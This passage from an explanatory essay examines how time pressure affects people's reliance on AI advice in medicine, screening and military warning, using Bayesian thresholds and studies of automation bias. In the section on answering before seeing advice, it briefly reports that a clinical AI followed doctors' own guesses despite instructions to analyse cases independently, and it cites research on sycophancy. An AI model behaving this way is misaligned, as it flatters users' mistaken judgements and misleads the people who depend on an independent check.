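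Showing the advice first saved an average of 14 seconds with almost no loss in score, but people saved that time by quickly accepting good answers and lost points by copying bad ones. In missile warning or targeting, one wrong recommendation can matter more than a hundred correct ones, so a design that leads an officer to copy more bad answers is a poor choice even if the total score holds up. The participants could also check the AI's explanation against rules in front of them, while an officer usually has nothing as easy to check it against.

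In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a timer. When advice came first, over-reliance rose only slightly, from 51 to 56 percent, and the rise was not statistically significant. This may be because people kept their faster habits after the timer disappeared, which made the two conditions more alike. If officers behave the same way, those who learn the job on busy shifts may keep working at that pace on quiet ones.

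Swaroop and colleagues also describe work by Cao and others that separately shortened the time people had for a first look and the time they had to reconsider after seeing the machine's advice. Shortening the first look did not consistently make people rely more on the advice. Shortening the time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. People without time to change their minds keep the answer they already have, which is likely to be the machine's if the advice came first and is their own if they judged first.

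This would explain much of the disagreement between experiments, but not all of it. The luggage screeners in the 2021 study saw the advice first and still did not rely on it more when rushed. Designers can also provide support throughout the decision, rather than only before or after it. *Beyond Recommendations* tested this with 32 professional pilots who had to decide where to divert a flight. The continuous support helped the pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they also received recommendations.

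### Wrong advice accepted and right advice refused

Moving towards the machine's advice does no harm if the advice is right, so the officer needs to be able to tell good advice from bad. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment that suggests this ability can be weak. In it, 129 members of the public judged whether two photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. They gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and answered again with no time limit. They knew that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

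After a 2-second view, people changed their answer in 17.7 percent of trials, compared with 14.8 percent after 10 seconds. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance, but note that hurried people were wrong more often at first and so had more opportunity to change. Across all time limits, the system's help raised accuracy from 65 to 79 percent, still far below the system's own accuracy. The shorter view did not significantly increase acceptance of the system's errors, but each person saw only two such errors per time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. Accuracy on those trials did fall more after a 2-second view, by 44 percent of its initial value, than after 10 seconds, when it fell by 31 percent.

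The published figures also suggest that when people disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer in roughly half of the cases where it was right and roughly 40 percent of those where it was wrong. Their own confidence made a much bigger difference. People who said they were guessing switched in about 30 percent of all trials, while people who felt definite switched in about 7 percent. These figures were almost the same whether the system was right or wrong. By that stage the photographs were gone, so participants could check the system's answer only against their memory and how sure they felt.

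Kahn and colleagues used a task closer to air defence. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Each participant used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile, with a time limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

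In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). These totals include trials with correct advice, which could not have led anyone into error. In a separate analysis of only the 870 trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

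Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials (229 of 516 for the cadets and 718 of 1,592 for the public). They call this algorithm aversion, but much of it probably was not. The totals are about as large as they would be if they included every easier trial with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. If they did, then since about half of the advice was right, the cadets would have received correct advice roughly 258 times and kept their answer 229 times. Most of them had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

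The result on wrong advice is firmer, but its cause is unclear. The cadets had military training and some teaching about AI. They were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in untimed practice, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is barely above chance. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answer, and an adjustment based on five practice trials may not remove that difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also students who volunteered for a small course bonus, not serving officers with lives at stake.

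The experiment also doesn't show what a deadline does, because every test trial had one. Encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the description said the adviser had been extensively tested as when it said the adviser was still being tested. The same information made almost no difference to how often members of the public changed theirs. An officer cannot verify a particular recommendation from a description of past testing, but under a 10-second limit that description may be all the officer has to go on.

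Professionals can follow bad advice in large numbers even in studies not designed to put them under time pressure. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. These results are not comparable with the 7 percent in the tumour-cell experiment, because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all consultations, including those in which the program was right.

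Experience helped in the tumour-cell experiment too. The most experienced group relied on the program less than the least experienced group by about 0.18, three times the effect of the countdown, though only two participants had less than five years' experience. Relying less can also mean ignoring good advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, found that medical students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely both to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. Telling these groups to trust the AI less would lead them to follow less of its bad advice but also to ignore more of its good advice.

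The second fault can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and replaced it with their own wrong judgement.

### Do deadlines increase deference?

Only some of these experiments compared the same task with more and less time. The table lists five that also recorded how people used the advice. In two more, the simulated drone task and Rice and Keller's experiment, people depended more on the aid under time pressure.

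| Experiment | Participants | Time pressure | What changed under more pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | 10-second countdown or none | Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54; wrong advice overturned correct judgements equally often |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 members of the public | Faces visible for 2, 5 or 10 seconds | People changed more answers; no significant rise in accepted errors |
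| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 316 online participants | 60-second timer or none | Over-reliance rose from 41 to 59 percent with advice first, and marginally with advice second |
| Rieger and colleagues | 45 novices | 5 or 10 seconds per bag | No greater dependence on the aid |
| Cummings and colleagues | People playing strike planners | Tighter timing late in the mission | More calls to the automation; no significant shift in strategy |

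Deadlines do not reliably increase deference. People under pressure often use the machine's advice more, but the effect is often small, and some of it is a reasonable response to their own judgement getting worse. There is less evidence that they accept more wrong advice. The clearest case in the table comes from an experiment with logic puzzles about aliens, where it happened only when the advice came first. None of these experiments tested serving officers in a real emergency, where fear, fatigue and responsibility could change the result in either direction.

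The experiments agree much more on how time pressure affects people working without help. Pathologists made less accurate estimates, participants matched faces less well, screeners performed worse, and junior doctors got far more scenarios wrong. An officer in a hurry can therefore catch fewer of the machine's mistakes without becoming more deferential. The officer may still overrule a bad recommendation after noticing the mistake, but be less likely to notice it.

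## When a quick check can improve the decision

An officer with two spare minutes could phone a radar station, look through a second camera or reread the data on the screen. Rushed checks are less accurate, but even a poor check can be worth making. Whether it is depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and whether the result could change the officer's decision.

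### What an alarm means

Suppose that 1 case in every 1,000 is a real threat, and that the machine raises an alarm for 99 percent of real threats and 1 percent of harmless cases. An officer who has heard that the machine is 99 percent accurate might treat an alarm as near proof. But harmless cases are so common that even 1 percent of them greatly outnumber the threats. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are threats, and the machine flags 99 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, and it flags 999. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

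99 / (99 + 999) = 0.09, or about 9 percent.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Its handiest version uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of real threats that produce the evidence, divided by the share of harmless cases that do. For the alarm it is 99 / 1 = 99, so the odds of a threat rise from 1:999 to 99:999, or roughly 1:10. A threat is about ninety times more likely than before the alarm, but the alarm is still probably false.

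### The point at which to act

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_false the cost of acting against something harmless, and C_miss the cost of not acting against a real threat. Holding back costs p × C_miss on average, and acting costs (1 − p) × C_false. Acting is the better choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If acting on a false alarm is as harmful as ignoring a real one, the officer should act only when the alarm has more than a 50 percent chance of being real. If ignoring a real alarm is five times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17 percent. An alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real is below both thresholds.

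The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine in 1975 as the therapeutic threshold. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill and must be treated quickly. But they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is hard on the patient.

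Missile warning also uses different thresholds for different actions. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 instruction from the US military command responsible for nuclear forces. Commanders in a theatre of war accept more false reports in return for speed, because short-range missiles arrive quickly and the warning serves mainly to protect troops. Warning of an attack on North America has to be nearly free of error, because a false warning could contribute to a nuclear war. The same satellites supply both kinds of warning, so one flash of infrared light could justify sending troops to shelter without justifying a warning to the president.

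### What a hasty check is worth

Suppose the officer can run a quick check that confirms 80 percent of real threats but also 20 percent of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 20 = 4 if the check confirms the alarm and 20 / 80 = 1/4 if it does not. Confirmation raises the probability of a threat from 9 percent to about 28 percent, and failure to confirm lowers it to about 2.4 percent.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the probability that the alarm is real stays below the 50 percent threshold after either result. The officer should hold back whatever the check shows, so the check can't improve the decision, even though it gives information about the alarm.

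If a miss costs five times as much, the threshold of 17 percent lies between the two results, and the check decides the matter. Take the cost of one false action as the unit. Without the check, the officer holds back and pays 5 whenever the threat was real, which averages 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 per alarm. With the check, the officer acts on 20 percent of the false alarms and misses 20 percent of the real threats:

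0.91 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.20 × 5 = 0.27

The table repeats the calculation for other costs.

| Cost of a miss, in false actions | Threshold for acting | Best response to the alarm alone | Expected cost without the check | Expected cost with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Hold back | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 17% | Hold back | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 9.1% | Hold back, barely | 0.90 | 0.36 |
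| 50 | 2.0% | Act | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The check is useful if a miss is between about 2.5 and 40 times as bad as a false action. It helps most when the ratio is around 10, where the officer would otherwise be almost undecided. Above 40, the officer should act at once, because even the 2.4 percent chance of a miss that remains when the check fails to confirm is too great a risk.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to order a test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two limits from Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 model, both based on how likely the disease is. Below the lower limit, a doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper limit, the doctor treats without testing. With the hasty check and a miss that is five times as harmful as a false alarm, those limits would be about 5 and 44 percent.

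### Checks that repeat the machine's mistake

These results assume that the check's error rates hold for the cases the machine has flagged. Suppose the machine raised a false alarm because a database lists a clinic as a barracks. An officer who looks up the building in the same database will also see it listed as a barracks, however carefully he reads the entry. If all the false alarms are of this kind, the check confirms them all along with every real threat, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 9 percent.

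American officials made this mistake without AI in 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, about 300 metres away. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), an intelligence officer had only a street address and estimated the building's position with a land-navigation method too imprecise for air strikes. Military reviewers then checked the coordinates against a database where an analyst had already entered them. George Tenet, the CIA's director, called this a "circular process". Others looked for embassies and hospitals nearby and found none, because the databases still listed the embassy at its old address, four miles away.

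Some CIA and Defense Department staff could have provided independent evidence because they knew where the embassy was, but nobody asked them. One intelligence officer, who had come across the target by chance, remembered that the supply agency was a block away. He phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. When he called again on the day itself, the aircraft was already on its way. The reviewers had about three weeks, so more time alone would not have prevented the mistake.

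The machine and the check usually share some errors but not all. Suppose the check repeats the machine's mistake in half of the false alarms and confirms 20 percent of the rest, so that it confirms 60 percent of all false alarms. A confirmation then raises the probability that an alarm is real from 9 percent to only 12 percent. That is below the 17 percent threshold for acting, so the check cannot improve the decision. An officer who does not know about the overlap will still take a confirmation to mean a 28 percent probability and act on it. The expected loss per alarm is then 0.64, compared with 0.45 for an officer who makes no check.

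*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this error correlation neglect and shows that it can make a person decide worse with informative advice than without it. In the paper's medical example, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If they work from different evidence, two flags raise that chance to 83.1 percent. If both look at the same X-ray, the AI adds almost nothing to what an expert already knows. In the paper's model, a more capable AI does not reduce this overlap unless it also gets a new source of information.

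The American warning system is designed to make its checks independent by detecting a launch with both infrared and radar, which the 2011 instruction calls dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false infrared detection, but it does not produce a radar track.

A missing signal can also be evidence, if a real threat would probably have produced the signal or would have suppressed it. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, argue that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor carried considerable information, which American analysts misinterpreted. But Petrov's empty radar screens had a likelihood ratio of about 1, because it was too early for them to show an attack.

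### Waiting for a better answer

A longer check usually separates real threats from false alarms more reliably. Suppose the hasty check takes one minute, and a longer one takes four minutes but confirms 95 percent of real threats and only 5 percent of false alarms. If the delay did no harm, the longer check would reduce the expected loss from 0.27 to 0.07.

The longer check takes three more minutes, which may leave too little time to stop a real threat. If the response fails for a fraction q of the threats that the check confirms, the expected loss is about 0.07 + 0.43q. The longer check is still better if q is below about 0.48. This limit is high because delay does harm only in the 9 percent of alarms that are real, while a better check also prevents mistakes in the other 91 percent. If the check ends after the review window closes, q is 1 and the expected loss is 0.50. That is worse than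 ignoring the alarm, because the officer still acts on some false alarms and stops no threats.

In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an intelligence analyst updates the probability of an attack in each period and chooses between warning now and waiting for another signal. Each possible response needs a minimum lead time, and a warning that leaves less than that comes too late. The model follows one developing crisis, whereas an officer with a queue also has to count the harm to the cases that wait during the check.

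### When the officer has nothing to add

Many officers have no independent evidence, only the recommendation and a feeling about it. They can't tell which of two identical-looking alarms is more likely to be real, so the same response is best every time. It is better to work out that response beforehand and follow it as a fixed rule than to improvise during an alarm. The best rule may be not to follow the recommendation. In the example, where a miss is five times as bad as a false action, the best rule is never to act on the alarm alone.

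Departing from a good rule on a hunch does harm even if it happens only occasionally. Suppose a machine gives the right yes-or-no answer 90 percent of the time, and the officer reverses one answer in ten for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. The pair is then right in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82 percent of cases.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the machine helps only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong. The machine is wrong once in ten answers, so the officer would have to pick out its errors at more than five times the rate expected by chance. Some people can do this because their hunches draw on evidence the machine doesn't have. A nurse may think a patient looks ill because of signs that may not be in the record, and Petrov's belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles did not come from Oko.

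Experiments suggest that most people do not override a good AI well enough to outperform it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was the better of the two, but better than the human alone by 0.46 when the human was.

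Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird pictures, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

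Newer AI has not changed the average result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. The analysis also left out simple predictive models, so it is less relevant than the 2024 review to risk scores like those used in child protection.

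The main reply to these findings is that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 had told participants whether their answers were correct. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the combination tended to beat the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.30, though the true difference could be below zero. When people received explanations but no feedback, the combination fell short by 0.31. No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain these results. If the reply is right, feedback could help an emergency doctor, who often finds out what was wrong with the patient. It would help much less in missile warning,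 where an officer may serve a whole career without seeing a real attack.

People who could correct an AI's mistake may not be asked to step in at the right moment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on several subjects to members of the public and to GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of questions. A system that chose between their answers by comparing their confidence gained 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. Experts might do better, but a low confidence score on the screen is a poor guide to when an officer should step in.

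If a person's judgement is independent of the AI's, a more promising way to use it is to combine the two. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, researchers combined diagnoses that doctors and language models had made separately, and the result was more accurate than either group's diagnoses. The researchers used a formula to combine them, so no doctor had to decide when to overrule the AI.

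### Unknown odds and unknown costs

In a rare crisis, nobody knows the starting probability, which the example set at 1 in 1,000. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate it. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges that probabilities based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy". The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters when a miss is five times as bad as a false action.

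| Real threats | After the alarm | Check confirms | Check does not confirm | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 4% | 0.2% | Hold back without checking |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 28% | 2.4% | Check, and act if it confirms |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 80% | 20% | Act without checking |

A tenfold error in either direction makes the check worthless, and errors that large are easy to make about an event that has never happened.

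The harms of each mistake are just as hard to compare. Even doctors, who have far more data, have not agreed on how to determine the therapeutic threshold (the probability of disease above which they should treat), according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. Individual doctors and patients also weigh the same risks differently. In missile warning, either mistake could kill millions of people, and a government cannot calculate how to weigh one against the other.

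So the formula cannot give an officer a reliable figure, such as 17 percent, for a nuclear alarm. It can still rule out some options, because the decision often depends only on whether the share of real threats falls within a broad range. If a miss does five times as much harm, the hasty check is useful when between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 125 cases are real threats. An organisation that does not know whether its own case falls within such a range has no grounds for assuming that the check helps.

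False alarms, unlike attacks, are common enough to count. If a system has raised 300 alarms and all were false, a standard rule of thumb gives, with 95 percent confidence, a share of real alarms below about 3 / 300, or 1 percent. This estimate applies to the next alarm only if it arises under the same conditions as the earlier ones, which may not be true in a crisis. Designers can allow for this by writing a rule that treats attacks as more likely in a crisis. The officer must then avoid counting the crisis again as a reason to believe the alarm.

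The case for independent evidence is stronger when the machine's reliability is unknown. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) prove that someone who knows exactly how the machine's errors behave can benefit from any new information it provides. Someone who does not know can be sure of a benefit only if the machine is at least somewhat informative. Its errors must also not tend to coincide with the person's own, unless the machine is good enough, and the person's judgement poor enough, to make up for it. Byun and Wilder also compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and found that the errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about world events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone counts as an error for both, but 0.96 is so high that the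 human forecasters and the models were making nearly the same mistakes.

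## Reviews that fit into minutes

Some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes on the job comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-protection hotline workers a program that uses county records on the family to score each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and what the caller says is often not enough to establish whether a child is at risk. For a time, some of the program's database queries wrongly returned zero, as if a family had no history with the county. Most scores stayed about right, but some were too low and others too high.

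De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores on the workers' screens with the scores the program should have produced. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 percent of reports for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent otherwise. When the correct score was high enough to make an investigation the default, workers sent reports for investigation about equally often whatever score they saw, even one that was more than 12 points too low.

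Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the program labelled an investigation mandatory, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without one. Workers investigated 66 percent of all reports with that label, and 57 percent of those labelled by mistake. They showed no clear sign of discounting overestimates below the highest scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several things helped. The workers had heard the call, which the program had not used. They had access to the original county records, where the family's history was still correct, and time to read them. They had also learned the job before the program existed. The study looked back at past decisions, so it cannot separate these causes, and its "correct" score is only what a working program would have displayed. But the social workers who visited the families reached similar conclusions.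 In the 11 to 15 band, they accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15 percent of the others.

An officer with one minute cannot read hundreds of database fields, but can do a shorter version of what the call workers did if the organisation has prepared for it.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Before the machine's recommendation appears, the officer looks at the radar track, the X-ray or the patient and records an answer, such as "hostile", "harmless" or "cannot tell". Pressing a button after a quick look might take ten seconds. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, hurried participants who answered first copied fewer bad answers but needed 14 seconds more per case. This step can catch errors that a trained person would see in the raw data, but not mistakes the officer would also make, and it doesn't help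 someone who cannot do the task alone.

People can still abandon a correct first answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed pictures of the ear and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, they accepted the AI's in 395 of 499 cases. They were usually right to do so, and over the whole study they corrected 384 of their own errors while turning 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. But when the clinician was right and the AI was wrong, clinicians gave up 13 correct diagnoses and, by the published counts, kept between 19 and 33, which means they abandoned the right answer in 28 to 41 percent of these cases.

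Answering first also has a drawback when the AI is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent and took 631 seconds per case, compared with 82 percent and 688 seconds for those who answered first. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so relying on it early was a good strategy. Answering first helps protect against the AI's errors, so it is most useful when nobody knows how good the AI is.

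In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it followed the doctors' answers anyway. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes the risk of a loop in which a doctor's mistaken guess steers the model, and the model's confident reply then seems to confirm the guess. The paper includes an untested proposal to record both judgements before either side sees the other's. The simplest precaution is to keep the officer's first answer out of the AI's input.

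In missile warning, the siren is the machine's advice, so the officer cannot judge the case without it. They could still write down what the other sensors show before reading the reliability score.

### Old data and independent sources

To check the age and source of the data, the officer reads when each important input was last observed and where it came from. This may take ten seconds if the main screen displays both, or minutes if the officer has to open another database. The check catches stale information, such as the old address that American databases still held for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The date must be that of the observation, because copying an old entry into a new database can give it a new date. The check does not catch new data that are wrong, such as the satellite signal in Petrov's case, which was up to date but false.

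Research on AI chatbots gives this step some support. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones when the answers came with sources. People also treated contradictions within an explanation as a warning sign. But *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that few people in such experiments open the sources and inspect the evidence. An officer with a minute left is unlikely to be more diligent, so the date and origin should be on the screen, not behind a link.

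The next step is to consult one source that does not share the machine's data or model. Checking a second display can take seconds, while finding a person to ask can take several minutes. The second source can catch faults in the machine's data or reasoning, as the caller's own account probably did in Allegheny County. The check fails when both sources share a mistake or when the second could not have detected the threat yet.

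People may follow wrong automated advice even when they can see independent evidence against it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 percent did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake.

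Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two failures that could produce such a result. In weak automation bias, people never consult the contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, they know about it but follow the machine anyway. Requiring the officer to check the second source and record what it shows can prevent the weak form. The strong form requires a different remedy, such as a rule agreed beforehand for what to do when the sources conflict.

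### Finding the weak assumption

An officer can also ask what would show the recommendation to be wrong. The officer names one thing that must be true if the recommendation is right, such as "this building is still a barracks", and checks it. Naming it may take 15 seconds, but the time needed to check it depends on the source. The question is useful mainly because it directs the independent check to where the machine is most likely to have failed. It cannot uncover an assumption that the officer never thinks of.

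The wording of the question seems to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another said how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions, and doing both brought no extra benefit. The study modestly supports asking about assumptions, though its tasks involved no emergency, and it gives a reason not to add more questions.

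The officer should separately check whether the system has been tested on cases like this one by comparing the case with a short list of tested conditions, such as the region, the weather, the type of target or the patient's age. This takes a few seconds but is not feasible without a good list. The check would have flagged a problem when Maven's image recognition for the Middle East was brought to Ukraine. It cannot catch ordinary errors in cases that fall within the tested conditions.

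The machine's confidence score is a poor substitute for the list. Xu and colleagues measured how well GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The best method reached 0.81 on a general set of questions, but every method scored about 0.5 on questions about detecting deception. Adjusting those scores afterwards could not help, because they contained no information about which answers were right. A score that works well in ordinary conditions can become useless in unusual ones, and the officer would see no difference on the screen.

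Officers also may not notice when a decision falls outside their expertise. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) point out that prompts to think harder rely on people recognising the limits of their competence, which they often fail to do in a neighbouring field that feels familiar. They propose that the AI adjust its warnings to a profile of the user's expertise. Their pilot showed that language models do adjust their warnings this way, but it did not test whether people make better decisions as a result.

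### A short call to a colleague

A phone call to a colleague can fit into 30 to 60 seconds if the officer follows a script. The officer presents the case, asks what the colleague sees, and reveals the machine's recommendation only after the colleague answers. An open conversation could easily use up the available time, and starting with "the system says it's hostile" exposes the colleague to the machine's influence too.

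A call to a colleague can catch slips and bring in something the officer does not know, like the intelligence officer's memory of where the Yugoslav supply agency actually was. It adds little if the colleague is looking at the same faulty display. Colleagues can also be wrong, and people seem to follow them as readily as they follow an AI. The radiology paper on sycophancy cites work by Gaube and others in which wrong advice made physicians less accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist.

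Separate judgements help, but only to a limited extent. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, individuals who were not shown the model's suggestions answered 43.5 percent of the questions correctly, while the majority answer among up to three such people was correct 49.9 percent of the time. Two people who disagree have no majority, so a call to one other person mostly tells the officer whether there is a disagreement worth resolving. Formal two-person rules go further by letting the second person stop the action.

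### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that a machine's explanation can replace these checks, as designers often hope, only if it lets people verify the answer quickly. Other explanations tend to raise trust whether the machine is right or wrong, which improves results when the machine is better than the person and harms them when it is worse.

Under a deadline, an explanation is useful only if the officer can check it in less time than it would take to do the task. An officer with a receiver can quickly check the explanation "The boat is sending no civilian identification signal." Checking "The boat's movement resembles that of earlier attackers" takes longer because the officer would have to study the earlier attackers. Both explanations may accurately describe the machine's reasoning, but only the first lets the officer find a mistake in time.

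Most of the recent results fit this account. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, which could be chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction could partly tell its good predictions from its bad ones. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and accuracy did not improve. Persuasive explanations also slowed people down, which is a particular problem for an officer with little time.

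There is also good evidence that explanations can help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. With the AI's answer alone, people agreed with 62.5 percent of its correct answers and recovered from 27.5 percent of its wrong ones. When a language model also explained the answer, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text. Fok and Weld would expect explanations to work in this situation, yet people still missed more than half of the errors. An officer looking at a radar track that an AI has classified has much less to check an explanation against.

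### Two suggested answers, or a task in parts

Showing an officer the machine's second choice may not be enough to make them consider it. Xu and colleagues tested this approach on 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On questions the model had answered correctly, this raised human accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. On those it had got wrong, accuracy rose only from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, a gain that could be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. They tended to focus on the first suggestion and neglect the second, even when the second was correct.

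The contrast between the two headline figures is less certain than it looks, because the margins of error overlap and the questions the model got wrong were also harder for people. Still, people's successes and failures fit Fok and Weld's account. Suggestions helped when they narrowed a long text to one point a person could look up, and did harm when checking was tedious and the suggestion offered a shortcut.

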